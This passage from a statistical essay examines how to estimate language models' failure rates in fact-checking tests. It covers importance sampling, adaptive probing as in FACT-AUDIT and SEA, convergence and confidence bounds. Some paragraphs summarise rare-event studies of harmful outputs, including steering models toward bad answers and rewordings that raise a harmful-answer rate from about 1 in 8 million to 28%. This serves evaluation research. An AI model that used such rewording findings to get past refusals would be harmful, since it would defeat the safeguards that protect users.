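A surrogate trained mainly on known failures can also lead the tester back to the same failures repeatedly. Dietrich and colleagues, who test control systems such as automatic braking, therefore choose some inputs at random. They choose the rest from inputs near the predicted boundary between success and failure for which the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. After mapping the failing region, they use it in a defensive mixture for the estimate. They can do this because their inputs are numbers, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car in front, so they can calculate any input's probability under both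 p and q.

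## Whether weights can be computed for generated claims

Kim and colleagues could weight every failure because a program chose the numbers in their arithmetic problems with known probabilities. In FACT-AUDIT, GPT-4o writes the claims, and nobody knows how likely it was to write any of them. Lin and colleagues still start from the importance-sampling formula, and their published algorithm includes the weight p(x)/q(x) in the step that stores results in the memory pool. But they later call p and q intractable, and every score they report is an unweighted average.

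An appendix adds that they treat the probability density of each test item as uniform. It doesn't specify which claims this covers, or whether it applies to p, q or both. If both were uniform over the same claims, every weight would be 1 and the method would be plain sampling. If only p were uniform, the tester would still need q(x).

Lin and colleagues defend the unweighted average as an upper bound. They reason that the test samples only where q is high and p/q is below 1, so leaving out the weights can only raise the average. If that were right, FACT-AUDIT might exaggerate a model's limitations but could never understate them. (Their argument uses 1 divided by the grade instead of F, but it has the same form for either.)

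### When the raw failure rate is an upper bound

The covariance of F and w is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

Cov_q(F, w) = E_q[F·w] − E_q[F] × E_q[w].

If q covers p, then E_q[F·w] = μ and the average weight is 1, which gives

μ = E_q[F] + Cov_q(F, w).

So the raw failure rate is an upper bound on μ exactly when the covariance is zero or negative, meaning that failures do not tend to fall on the claims the test under-samples. The bound holds in the two-group newsroom with an even split, where the covariance is −17.1 percentage points and μ is therefore 17.1 points below the raw rate of 21%.

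Lin and colleagues rely on a different condition, and it undermines their conclusion. Weights that average 1 can't all be below 1, so if every weight is below 1 wherever q draws claims, q misses part of p. The formula then leaves out any failures in that part.

Here is an invented example in which GPT-4o writes claims only about national statistics, while half of what the newsroom receives is local rumours.

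| Kind of claim | p | Failure probability, r | q | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National statistics | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Local rumours | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | none |

The raw failure rate is 10% and the weighted one is 5%, so leaving out the weights raised the average. But μ is 20%, twice the raw rate that was supposed to be its upper bound. A gap like this is realistic, because GPT-4o generates claims from its training data, which can't include what people in one town started saying last week.

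The argument fails even if it only means that claims with large weights rarely turn up in a test of about 1,000. If q draws one local rumour per 1,000 claims, q covers p, but the raw failure rate is still about 10%.

The bound should usually hold if the search works well, since the claims it neglects will mostly be ones the model gets right. However, FACT-AUDIT's results raise a doubt. Lin and colleagues assume that the initial scenarios together reproduce p. If so, the seed claims would be a plain sample from p, and their failure rate would estimate μ without any weights. But IMR fell as the Prober added claims, so the later average would tend to be below μ, not above it. The weaker part of this argument is surely the assumption about p, as there's little reason to think that GPT-4o's seeds match what people ask about, but the fall in IMR still doesn't fit with the bound.

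FACT-AUDIT can still be useful, because importance sampling is a sensible guide to where to look for failures even if the tester doesn't calculate any weights.

### Rankings from different tests

Each model in FACT-AUDIT answered its own set of claims, so the scores partly reflect differences between the tests. The published claim counts are all multiples of 30, which suggests that each scenario had 30 claims and that the number of scenarios ranged from 27 (for Llama2-13B) to 40 (for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B).

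Such differences can reverse a ranking. In the next example, again invented, model B is worse than model A on both kinds of claim.

| Model | Fails on ordinary claims (%) | Fails on hard claims (%) | Hard claims in its test (%) | Score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 40 | 50 | 21.0 |
| B | 3 | 50 | 25 | 14.75 |

On A's test, B would have failed on 26.5% of the claims, 5.5 points more than A. B's published score is 6.25 points better only because A's test was harder, since the search was more successful at finding A's weaknesses. Valid upper bounds wouldn't settle the ranking either, because if A's failure rate is at most 21% and B's is at most 14.75%, either model could have the lower rate.

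The obvious remedy is to give every model the same claims. The 13 tests contain 13,470 claims in total, so a tester could take 100 at random from each test and give all 1,300 to each of the 13 models, which would produce 16,900 answers. FACT-AUDIT costs about 2.5 cents per claim, including writing the claim, so the answers should cost no more than about $420.

Testing both models on the same claims also makes comparisons more precise, because neither model gets a harder set. Suppose two models fail on 12% and 16% of 1,300 claims. If each model gets a separate set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. If they share a set and both fail on the same 8% of claims, it is about 1.0 point. Separate sets would need roughly twice as many claims per model to match that precision.

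The common set still contains claims that GPT-4o wrote against each model, and a search that worked especially well on one model would put that model at a disadvantage. To avoid this, the tester could compare any two models using only the 1,100 claims written against the other 11 models. The questions from SEA's cross-tests would allow the same kind of comparison. Results on a common set still don't estimate μ, because the claims don't come from p.

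### Designs that keep the weights computable

To calculate weights, the tester needs a program that makes the random choices, using probabilities the tester sets and records. The tester can still use a language model to suggest which claims should get a higher probability, and to write the text once the program has made the choice.

The simplest design uses a finite pool, as active testing does. Suppose GPT-4o flags 1,000 of the newsroom's 10,000 claims (each with p = 0.0001) as likely failures. The program takes half its draws from the flagged claims and half from the rest.

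| Claims | Number | q for each claim | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 0.000056 | 1.8 |

GPT-4o can revise its flags after each round, as long as the program records the q it used for each draw. But the test can only use claims from the pool, so unlike FACT-AUDIT, it can't generate new hard ones.

Templates can produce new claims. When a program picks each field independently, a claim's weight is the product of p/q over the fields. In the constitution template, the claim about Nepal in the 1950s had p = 0.0625 and q = 0.25 after the update, so its weight is 0.25.

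GPT-4o could turn the chosen fields into a natural sentence without spoiling the calculation. Let g be the probability that it writes a particular sentence for those fields. If its instructions stay the same throughout, then

w = (p(fields) × g) / (q(fields) × g) = p(fields) / q(fields).

The unknown g cancels. But if GPT-4o sees the model's past mistakes while it writes, g is different under q and no longer cancels.

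The same cancellation works for whole scenarios, and this is the easiest way to adapt FACT-AUDIT. The tester declares a mix in advance, such as 5% mismatched headlines, and gives each scenario s the weight p(s)/q(s). The search can then draw more often from scenarios where the model does badly, while GPT-4o writes new claims for each scenario from a fixed prompt. The resulting μ is the failure rate on claims that GPT-4o writes in the declared proportions. This is a narrower measure than the failure rate on the newsroom's inbox, but its meaning is clear.

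Even FACT-AUDIT's published results depend on the choice of mix. The next table shows IMR for two models, recalculated with different proportions of complex claims, fake news and rumours.

| Mix | Llama2-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As tested | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| One third each | 47.4 | 46.6 |
| Half rumours, a quarter each of the others | 51.3 | 46.9 |

Llama2-7B is ahead on the mix that Lin and colleagues used but behind on the other two. On complex claims alone, Gemini-Pro (30.21%) ranks ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32.71%), the reverse of their overall order. These recalculated figures correct only the proportions of the three groups. Within each group, the Prober still chose claims using the model's past scores.

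A proper version would also need to change how GPT-4o writes the seeds. Lin and colleagues set the Inquirer's randomness to zero, so repeating a scenario would tend to produce the same ten claims. Some randomness would vary the claims, but those in one response may still resemble one another, so the tester should treat each response as a single draw when calculating the standard error.

A scenario that the Appraiser adds during the test has a weight of zero if it has no share of the declared mix, so its failures don't affect the estimate. If the tester gives it a share after seeing how badly the model did, μ has changed in response to the results. It is probably best to report the scenario's failures separately and include it in the mix for the next test.

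### Why token probabilities aren't enough

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the exact text, which appears to be the missing q(x).

But computing the weight also requires p(x), and no formula gives the probability that a newsroom will receive a particular sentence. The tester could train a second language model on the inbox and use its probabilities, but the estimate would then be based on that model's approximation of the inbox, not the inbox itself. A claim can also be worded in thousands of ways, so the probability of one sentence is not the probability of the claim.

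Even q(x) can be hard to compute. The Prober's prompt changes after every result, but this is manageable if the tester saves each prompt and the token probabilities that go with it. The Quality Inspector is a bigger problem because it can rewrite a seed claim. The probability of the final text is then a sum over every draft that GPT-4o might have turned into it, which nobody can calculate. The Inquirer's zero randomness is also a problem because, in theory, it gives one response a probability of 1 and every other response 0, so q covers almost none of p.

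Even if the tester had both probabilities, the weight would still be the product of one ratio per token. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that modest differences accumulate over a long text. If q gives each token of a 40-token claim a probability 10% lower than p does, the weight is (1/0.9)⁴⁰, or about 68, and a few weights this large could dominate the estimate.

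### Estimating how often a model fails on one claim

Token probabilities are much more useful when the claim is fixed and only the answer varies. The tester then wants r(x), the chance that the model fails on claim x. Let a(y) be the probability that the tested model gives answer y, and b(y) the probability that an altered copy of the model gives it. Drawing answers from the copy gives

r(x) = E_b[F × a(y)/b(y)].

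A program with access to both models can calculate a(y) and b(y) exactly. The copy must be able to produce every failing answer that the original can.

Estimating the chance of a wrong verdict may not require sampling, because FACT-AUDIT's format puts the verdict before the justification. If the model gives the correct verdict, "Non-Factual", a probability of 97%, the chance of a wrong verdict is 3%. Yang and colleagues use a similar shortcut to get reliable reference values, adding up the probability of a chosen token at each step until it appears. Sampling is necessary to estimate the chance of a poor justification, and for models that reason at length before giving a verdict.

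In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter the copy by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes bad answers more likely. They use the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the change, and can mix some of the original model's probabilities into each step, much like a defensive mixture. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

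Most of their experiments concern harmful requests, but one measures hallucination, which is closer to fact-checking. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 20 leading questions and compared the results with 10,000 direct answers per question. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because it was rarer. They chose leading questions because typical ones almost never produced either behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use.

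Angell and colleagues also reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each and found that the chance of a bad answer could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the chance rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. If rewording affects factual claims at all similarly, a precise r(x) for one wording is a poor estimate of r(x) for the others.

For much rarer events, Yang and colleagues retrain the copy's weights. They show that the estimate's relative variance with N answers is

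(1/N) × [(1 − f)/f + D/f],

where f is the share of the copy's answers that fail, and D measures how unevenly the copy has raised the probabilities of different failing answers. If half of the copy's answers fail and D is zero, 100 answers give a relative standard error of 10%. For a failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million, direct sampling would need about a billion.

Real copies are less even than that. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation for training. But with 128 answers per estimate, the error bound that held for 95% of estimates still averaged a factor of about 16. These events were also simpler than a fact-checking failure, because no single token marks a subtly wrong justification. Each event was the appearance of a chosen token in text from GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2,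 so the researchers could train the copy by rewarding that token.

Weighting fails if the altered copy doesn't produce the same kinds of failure as the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested this on coding tasks with Qwen3-8B. They start with a model in which fine-tuning made a failure rare, then reverse and exaggerate the changes from fine-tuning until the failure is common. On one task, the altered copy's failures included none of the failing programs found by direct sampling, and two weighted estimates were only 1.3% and 1.6% of the directly measured rate.

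Their alternative is to use the token probabilities of the failing answers to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes as the alteration gets stronger, then extrapolate in a straight line back to the original model. On the same task, this gave 131% of the direct rate. With 1,024 labelled answers per batch, 37 of 41 such estimates were within a factor of three. However, the relationship isn't always linear, and one estimate was five times too high. A developer who had trained a fact-checker to stop making unit errors could use this method to estimate how rare they had become.

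Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the original model instead of the altered copy. They generate many answers at once, pausing at intervals to duplicate partial answers that look likely to fail and drop some of the others. Each partial answer carries a weight, which the program adjusts so that the estimate stays unbiased however well or badly the program predicts which answers will fail.

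The gains are modest. On a story-writing task where toxic output had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version Liu and colleagues highlight was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling, and one with a poor guide was only 0.38 times as efficient. They also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this task. Its estimates varied so much between runs that it was only about 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling. The task was different and the implementation was another group's, but the result is a good reason not to assume a gain of 10 to 20 times in fact-checking.

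Answers sampled from the original model remain usable if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples, the relative error of the altered-copy method rose from 3.2% to 58.1%, while that of the best versions of their own method stayed below 3%. A tester who decided to count a grade of 4 as a failure too would face the same situation.

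The judge's false alarms would affect all of these methods, and they matter even more when failures are this rare. If a model truly fails on a claim once in 10,000 tries, a judge that catches every failure but wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable answers as failures would make the failure rate look 11 times as high as it is. The methods also need access to the model's internals or its full token probabilities, which rules out most outside tests of commercial models.

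Because r(x) describes only one claim, the tester still has to average it over claims drawn from p to estimate μ. In the two-group newsroom, plain sampling with one answer per claim needs about 2,460 claims for a standard error of a tenth of μ. If the tester knew r(x) exactly for every claim drawn, and each hard claim had a 40% chance of failure, about 450 claims would be enough. If the model instead always failed on the same 40% of hard claims, the tester would need about 1,240, because knowing r(x) exactly would then help only with the ordinary claims.

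## What convergence can and cannot be guaranteed

Papers on adaptive tests often describe their results as converging, but the word can refer to three different things:

- The estimate of μ gets closer to the true failure rate.
- The proposal q settles down, ideally on one that draws failures efficiently.
- The search stops turning up new kinds of failure.

One kind of convergence can happen without the others. An estimate can converge while q keeps changing, and a search can stop finding new failures even though many remain. Nearly all the proofs are about the estimate's convergence.

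### The estimate under a fixed proposal

Suppose q stays the same throughout the test and covers every claim on which the model can fail. The values of F·w are then independent, with an average of μ. By the law of large numbers, their mean approaches μ as the number of claims N grows. By the central limit theorem, the error of that mean is roughly normal for large N, which gives the usual 95% interval:

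estimate ± 1.96 × σ/√N,

where σ² is the variance per draw. A better proposal reduces σ but leaves the √N alone. The next table shows this for the two-group newsroom, where μ is 3.9%.

| Claims | Standard error, plain sampling (points) | Standard error, 81/19 split (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 2,000 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 8,000 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Halving the error takes four times as many claims in either column. Testing more claims doesn't remove the judge's errors, because the estimate converges to the failure rate the judge would report.

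### A bound for a limited number of claims

The central limit theorem describes large samples, and 500 claims may not be enough. Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper limit that holds for any N above 1, provided the weights can't exceed a known maximum W, as a defensive mixture ensures. With probability at least 1 − β,

μ ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of F·w. The middle term shrinks like an ordinary standard error. The last term allows for rare failures with large weights that the sample may have missed.

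The table compares this limit with the usual one-sided limit for β = 0.05. The last row shows the unlucky but common case in which a test with 95% hard claims finds no failures among the ordinary claims.

| Ordinary / hard (%) | Claims | Estimate (%) | Usual limit (%) | Guaranteed limit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 / 50 | 500 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| 50 / 50 | 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
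| 5 / 95 | 500 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 35 |

In the last row, the usual limit is well below the true rate of 3.9%. The guaranteed limit is correct but useless, which is a clear sign that the test was badly designed. The tester has to take W from the proposal (here it is 19), not from the largest weight among the observed failures.

Dietrich and colleagues report that, in a simulation of a car braking, the gap between their limit and the true rate shrank roughly as 1/N. This is consistent with the √N rule, because the last term dominates while V is very small, which requires a nearly ideal proposal. In their harder test, with a simulated quadrotor, a million draws gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling and a true rate of about 1.37%.

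### How many draws a poor proposal needs

If q differs greatly from p, the required sample can be enormous. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as q neglects claims that are common in p. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that, under a condition that often holds in practice, about exp(KL(p‖q)) draws are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. Necessity here refers to the worst case, which is estimating the average weight. With far fewer draws, that average will probably come out well below its true value of 1.

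One of their examples is easy to restate in terms of claims. Suppose each claim has several independent yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a number. Each feature is present 75% of the time under p and 50% of the time under q. Each feature adds 0.131 to the divergence and so multiplies the required sample size.

| Features | Draws needed, exp(KL) | Draws suggested by the variance of the weights |
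| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 50 | 690 | 70,000 |
| 100 | 480,000 | 4.9 billion |

These figures give only the order of magnitude at which the estimate starts to work, not the sample size needed for a particular precision. The last column uses the χ²-divergence, which is the variance of the weights under q and the basis for the sample sizes in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020). A sample of this size is large enough but often much larger than necessary. However, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) constructs specific quantities for which the estimate is very likely to be significantly wrong if the sample is smaller than the required size.

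When the failure rate μ is small, accuracy is best measured by the ratio of the estimate to μ. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence is then from the distribution of failures to q, rather than from p to q. With plain sampling, exp(KL) is 1/μ, the number of claims that contains one failure on average.

This rule can be badly misleading when the weights vary a lot. For the newsroom test with 95% hard claims, it gives about 24 draws, slightly fewer than the 26 for plain sampling. Yet most tests of 500 claims with that split estimate about half the true rate. The theorem allows for this by adding a margin that depends on how much the logarithms of the weights vary, which is a great deal in this test.

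*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the margin with an exact condition. For a failure of weight w, drawn at random from those that occur under p, w/(μN) must tend to zero as the number of claims N grows. An ordinary failure has a weight of 19, which gives 19/(0.039N), or about 487/N. The tester therefore needs many times 487 claims, which fits the poor results with 500.

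Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against using the calculated variance to decide whether an estimate has converged, because that variance can be far too small, as it usually is in this newsroom test.

### Changing the proposal between rounds

In an adaptive test the results aren't independent, because each q depends on earlier answers. The estimate can still be unbiased. Let q_t be the proposal for claim t, chosen using only the results of earlier claims, and let Z_t = F_t × p(x_t)/q_t(x_t). Given those earlier results, q_t is fixed, so

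E[Z_t | earlier results] = Σ q_t(x) r(x) p(x)/q_t(x) = Σ p(x) r(x) = μ,

as long as q_t covers the failures. Each Z_t therefore averages μ whatever happened before, and so does the mean of N of them. The running total of Z_t − μ is a martingale, the mathematical term for a fair game. Past results can change how much is at stake on the next claim, but they can't tilt the game in either direction.

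The same property keeps errors from accumulating. When the tester draws claim t, the error on any earlier claim is already known and the new error averages zero, so the two are uncorrelated. The variance of the estimate is therefore the expected variance per draw, averaged over the claims and divided by N. If at least a tenth of the draws always come from p, the variance per draw in the newsroom can't exceed 0.388. With 10,000 claims, the standard error is at most 0.62 points, however badly the tester learns.

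Some common shortcuts break this argument:

- The tester drops or rewrites a claim after seeing the model's answer. The effective q then depends on the current result, not just on earlier ones.
- The tester gives more weight to rounds that look more precise. A round with no failures has a calculated variance of zero, so it would get all the weight.

Counting every claim equally avoids the last problem.

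### Stopping when the result looks good

The argument also assumes that N doesn't depend on the results. Suppose a model's failure rate is 4% and the tester samples directly from p. The tester stops after 50 claims if there are no failures and otherwise continues to 100. The chance of no failures in the first 50 is 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%. In those cases the tester reports 0%, but continuing to 100 claims would have given 2% on average. The expected estimate therefore falls from 4% to 4 − 0.13 × 2 = 3.74%.

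Deciding when to stop a test by looking at its results distorts intervals more than it distorts the average. If a tester calculates an ordinary 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points during a long test, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 19%. A tester who keeps going until the interval excludes a value they don't want will eventually succeed, even if that value is the true rate.

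FACT-AUDIT also has this problem, because GPT-4o receives the tested model's scores before deciding whether to stop. An ordinary confidence interval for the failure rate would be unreliable even if every claim had come from a known q.

A confidence sequence solves this. It gives an interval after every claim, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain μ, so the tester can stop at any moment for any reason. For plain sampling, one way to construct it is as follows:

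1. Before the test, guess a failure rate, say 5%.
2. After each claim, calculate how probable the results so far would be at 5%, and divide this by how probable they would be at some other rate m.
3. Exclude m if the ratio ever reaches 20.

If m is the true rate, the ratio is a martingale that starts at 1, so its expected value stays at 1. Because the ratio also can't be negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. The probability that the true rate is never ruled out is therefore at least 95%, even if the guess was poor.

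With 20 failures in 500 claims, this interval runs from about 2.1% to 6.8%, while the ordinary one runs from 2.3% to 5.7%. The extra width seems reasonable in exchange for being able to stop at any time. Versions also exist for weighted results from changing proposals, provided the weights have a known maximum.

### Whether the proposal converges

The estimate can converge even if the proposal q does not, because the martingale argument holds for any sequence of proposals that cover the failures. If q does converge, it may still be a poor proposal.

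In the cross-entropy method, the tester refits q to the weighted failures from one round. As the round gets larger, the weighted share of each field value converges by the law of large numbers, so the refitted q approaches the member of the chosen family closest to the distribution of failures in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Beh and colleagues show that any proposal at least as close to that distribution as p, by the same measure, draws failures at least as often as p. If the family includes p, the refit that q approaches therefore finds failures at least as often as plain sampling.

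It may not be any better, however, as happened in the constitution template when the model failed on each country in a different decade.

With rounds of a fixed size, q keeps fluctuating. If each round yields 13 equally weighted failures and Nepal's true share is 60%, the refitted share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Smoothing reduces the fluctuations but slows learning. If q converges and the weights are bounded, the ordinary confidence interval, computed with the variance under the final q, becomes valid for large N.

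The convergence proofs for the cross-entropy method don't cover a generator that learns through its prompt, as FACT-AUDIT's does. The proofs depend on a rule that moves q towards the weighted failures, and FACT-AUDIT's prompts don't guarantee any such movement. Lin and colleagues write that FACT-AUDIT iteratively converges to the desired q, but this is a design aim that hasn't been proved.

FACT-AUDIT's instructions even work against a stable q. The Prober must avoid the topics of earlier cases, so a claim that was likely in one round should become unlikely in the next. The memory pool also only grows within a scenario, so the process never returns to an earlier state. Many theorems that show a random process settles into a long-run pattern require such returns. SEA similarly removes each source error from the knowledge base to avoid circular searches. Changing q is a sensible way to find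 varied failures, but it means we shouldn't expect either system to converge to a fixed proposal.

### Failures that no search has found

Two models can give the same answers to every claim in a test even if only one of them always fails on claims about bridges, which the test didn't include. No analysis of the results could reveal this difference. An adaptive search wouldn't help, because it reacts only to the answers and would follow the same path for both models.

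Random sampling can't rule out such a region either, but it can limit how common it is. If the failure rate is μ, the chance of no failures in n independent draws from p is (1 − μ)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

μ ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: after n random claims without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that μ is below 3/n.

| Random claims without a failure | 95% upper limit on μ |
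| --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

At 66 cents a claim, the last row would cost about $198,000. If only a tenth of the draws come from p, the limit is ten times higher, at 30/n. If the proposal leaves out part of p, there is no such limit.

Kim and colleagues use a stricter version of this rule for templates on which a model never failed. For a two-sided interval at 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 5.3, so a million votes give an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate. But their million votes reuse the same stored answers. Each vote uses 16 answers, so the stored answers were enough for only one to two and a half independent votes on each of about 100,000 problems, or roughly 100,000 to 250,000 in total. The limit should therefore be roughly four to ten times as high.

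The rule of three applies when a test finds no failures. When it finds some, the tester may want to know how many of the model's failures belong to types that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers this with a simple count:

chance that the next claim reveals a new type of failure ≈ N₁/n,

where N₁ is the number of failure types that appeared exactly once in n claims. Suppose 2,000 random claims produce 80 failures, including 12 types that appeared once. The estimate is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. So of the 4% failure rate, about 0.6 points come from types of failure that the test hasn't found.

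To see why this works, let s_i be the chance that a random claim reveals failure type i. The expected number of types that appear exactly once in n draws is Σ n s_i(1 − s_i)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ s_i(1 − s_i)ⁿ⁻¹, the expected share of claims that would reveal a type not found in n − 1 draws. For large n, this is nearly the same as the expected share after n draws.

The proof requires independent draws from the same distribution. Adaptive searches violate this assumption, which can make the estimate too low or too high. SEA looks for paragraphs similar to known errors, so most types soon appear more than once and the estimate is too low. FACT-AUDIT asks for a new topic every time, so if each topic counted as a type, every failure would be unique and the estimate would imply that the search had barely begun. The estimate also depends on whether the tester counts "unit errors" as one type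 or separates inches from miles, and it is the same for one missing type as for a thousand rarer ones with the same combined probability.

Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many types of failure exist. If one finds 40 types, the other finds 50, and 20 are the same, then the second search found half of the first one's types. If it also found half of all types, there are about 100. Biologists use this method to count fish. It assumes that the searches are independent and that all types are equally easy to find, so two searches using the same generator would probably give too low a number.

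### Three curves that level off

The evidence for convergence in FACT-AUDIT, SEA and FactArena consists of curves showing how the results changed over the rounds.

| Test | Quantity | Change over the rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FACT-AUDIT | Failure rate (IMR) | Falls, then levels off |
| SEA | Cumulative error rate | Rises steeply, then levels off |
| SEA | Error rate in each round | Rises for most models, but is fairly flat for GPT-4o mini |
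| FactArena | Average accuracy on initially easy claims | Drops from 100% to 68%, then falls more slowly |

SEA and FactArena show models doing worse as the test goes on, as one would expect of a search for hard claims. FACT-AUDIT shows the opposite, with IMR falling. Lin and colleagues say this is because more test data give a more comprehensive evaluation and reveal the truly problematic cases. A simpler explanation is that the Prober's claims were easier than the seeds. Suppose a model fails on 20% of the ten seeds in a scenario and 10% of all later claims. If IMR is calculated over all claims so far, it falls to 15% after ten more claims and 13.3% after twenty. It falls and flattens even though the generator has not become better at finding hard claims.

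SEA's cumulative error rate can also hide progress because it averages over all rounds, so each new round has less influence than the last. In a hypothetical run, the error rate is 20% in the random first round, 40% in the second, and half a percentage point higher in each round after that.

| Round | Error rate in that round (%) | Cumulative error rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
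| 2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 44.0 | 39.8 |
| 20 | 49.0 | 43.3 |

The cumulative curve appears to level off at just over 43%, while the search keeps improving at the same pace. Song and colleagues interpret their plateau as a shift from high-impact errors to subtler or rarer ones. That may be right, but the curve doesn't show it, because the error rate doesn't measure how subtle or rare an error is.

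FactArena's slower decline may result mostly from its design. A claim advances to the next round only if every sampled model still judges it correctly, so fewer and fewer claims can change. Lin and colleagues report that the number of comparisons between models settled at around 220 by the second or third round, and take this as a sign of convergence. The 400 original claims produced about 24 comparisons each. At that rate, 220 comparisons would come from about nine claims, which is very little evidence about how models handle harder claims.

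### Testing what caused a plateau

A curve can level off because the search has found most of what there is to find. The next table lists four other explanations, each with an experiment to help check it.

| Explanation | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Averaging: earlier rounds mask changes in recent ones. | Plot each round separately. |
| Repetition: new claims expose the same mistakes again. | Group the failures by cause and count the new groups in each round. |
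| Exhausted generator: harder claims exist, but the generator can't write them. | Continue from the same history with another model or human writers. |
| Fixed budget: the run ended before the search reached other weaknesses. | Extend some runs to several times the budget, from several starting points. |

SEA's round-by-round curve shows that its plateau is partly due to averaging. Repetition is the more serious concern, given how many of the printed errors involve art. For FACT-AUDIT, the generator is the most obvious possible cause. Testing the effect of the budget is also affordable, since allowing four times as many claims per scenario would cost about $100 per model.

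Planting failures would test the search more directly. The tester could fine-tune a copy of the model to fail on, say, ten narrow kinds of claim, then run the search without giving the generator the list. If the search finds only three of the ten, a plateau on the original model is weak evidence that few failures remain. Finding all ten would be encouraging, but natural failures may be harder to find than planted ones.

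### What each kind of evidence supports

A tester could defend claims like these, which use figures from this section and FACT-AUDIT's results. Unless a claim mentions the judge, it assumes that the grades are correct or that the tester has corrected for the judge's errors.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Failures from any search, checked by people | "The model failed on these claims." |
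| An unweighted adaptive failure rate | "GPT-4o failed on 12% of the claims in this test, according to its judge." |
| 1,000 random claims from p with no failures | "We are 95% confident that the failure rate on this population is below 0.3%." |
| 10,000 weighted claims from a fixed, known q with bounded weights | "We are 95% confident that the failure rate on this population is below 4.6%." |
| A confidence sequence, stopped at any time | "We are 95% confident that the failure rate is between 2.1% and 6.8%, and our decision to stop doesn't affect this." |
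| Failure types in 2,000 random claims | "We estimate that 0.6% of claims would reveal a type of failure we haven't seen." |
| A curve that levels off | "This search, with this generator and budget, stopped changing the measured rate." |
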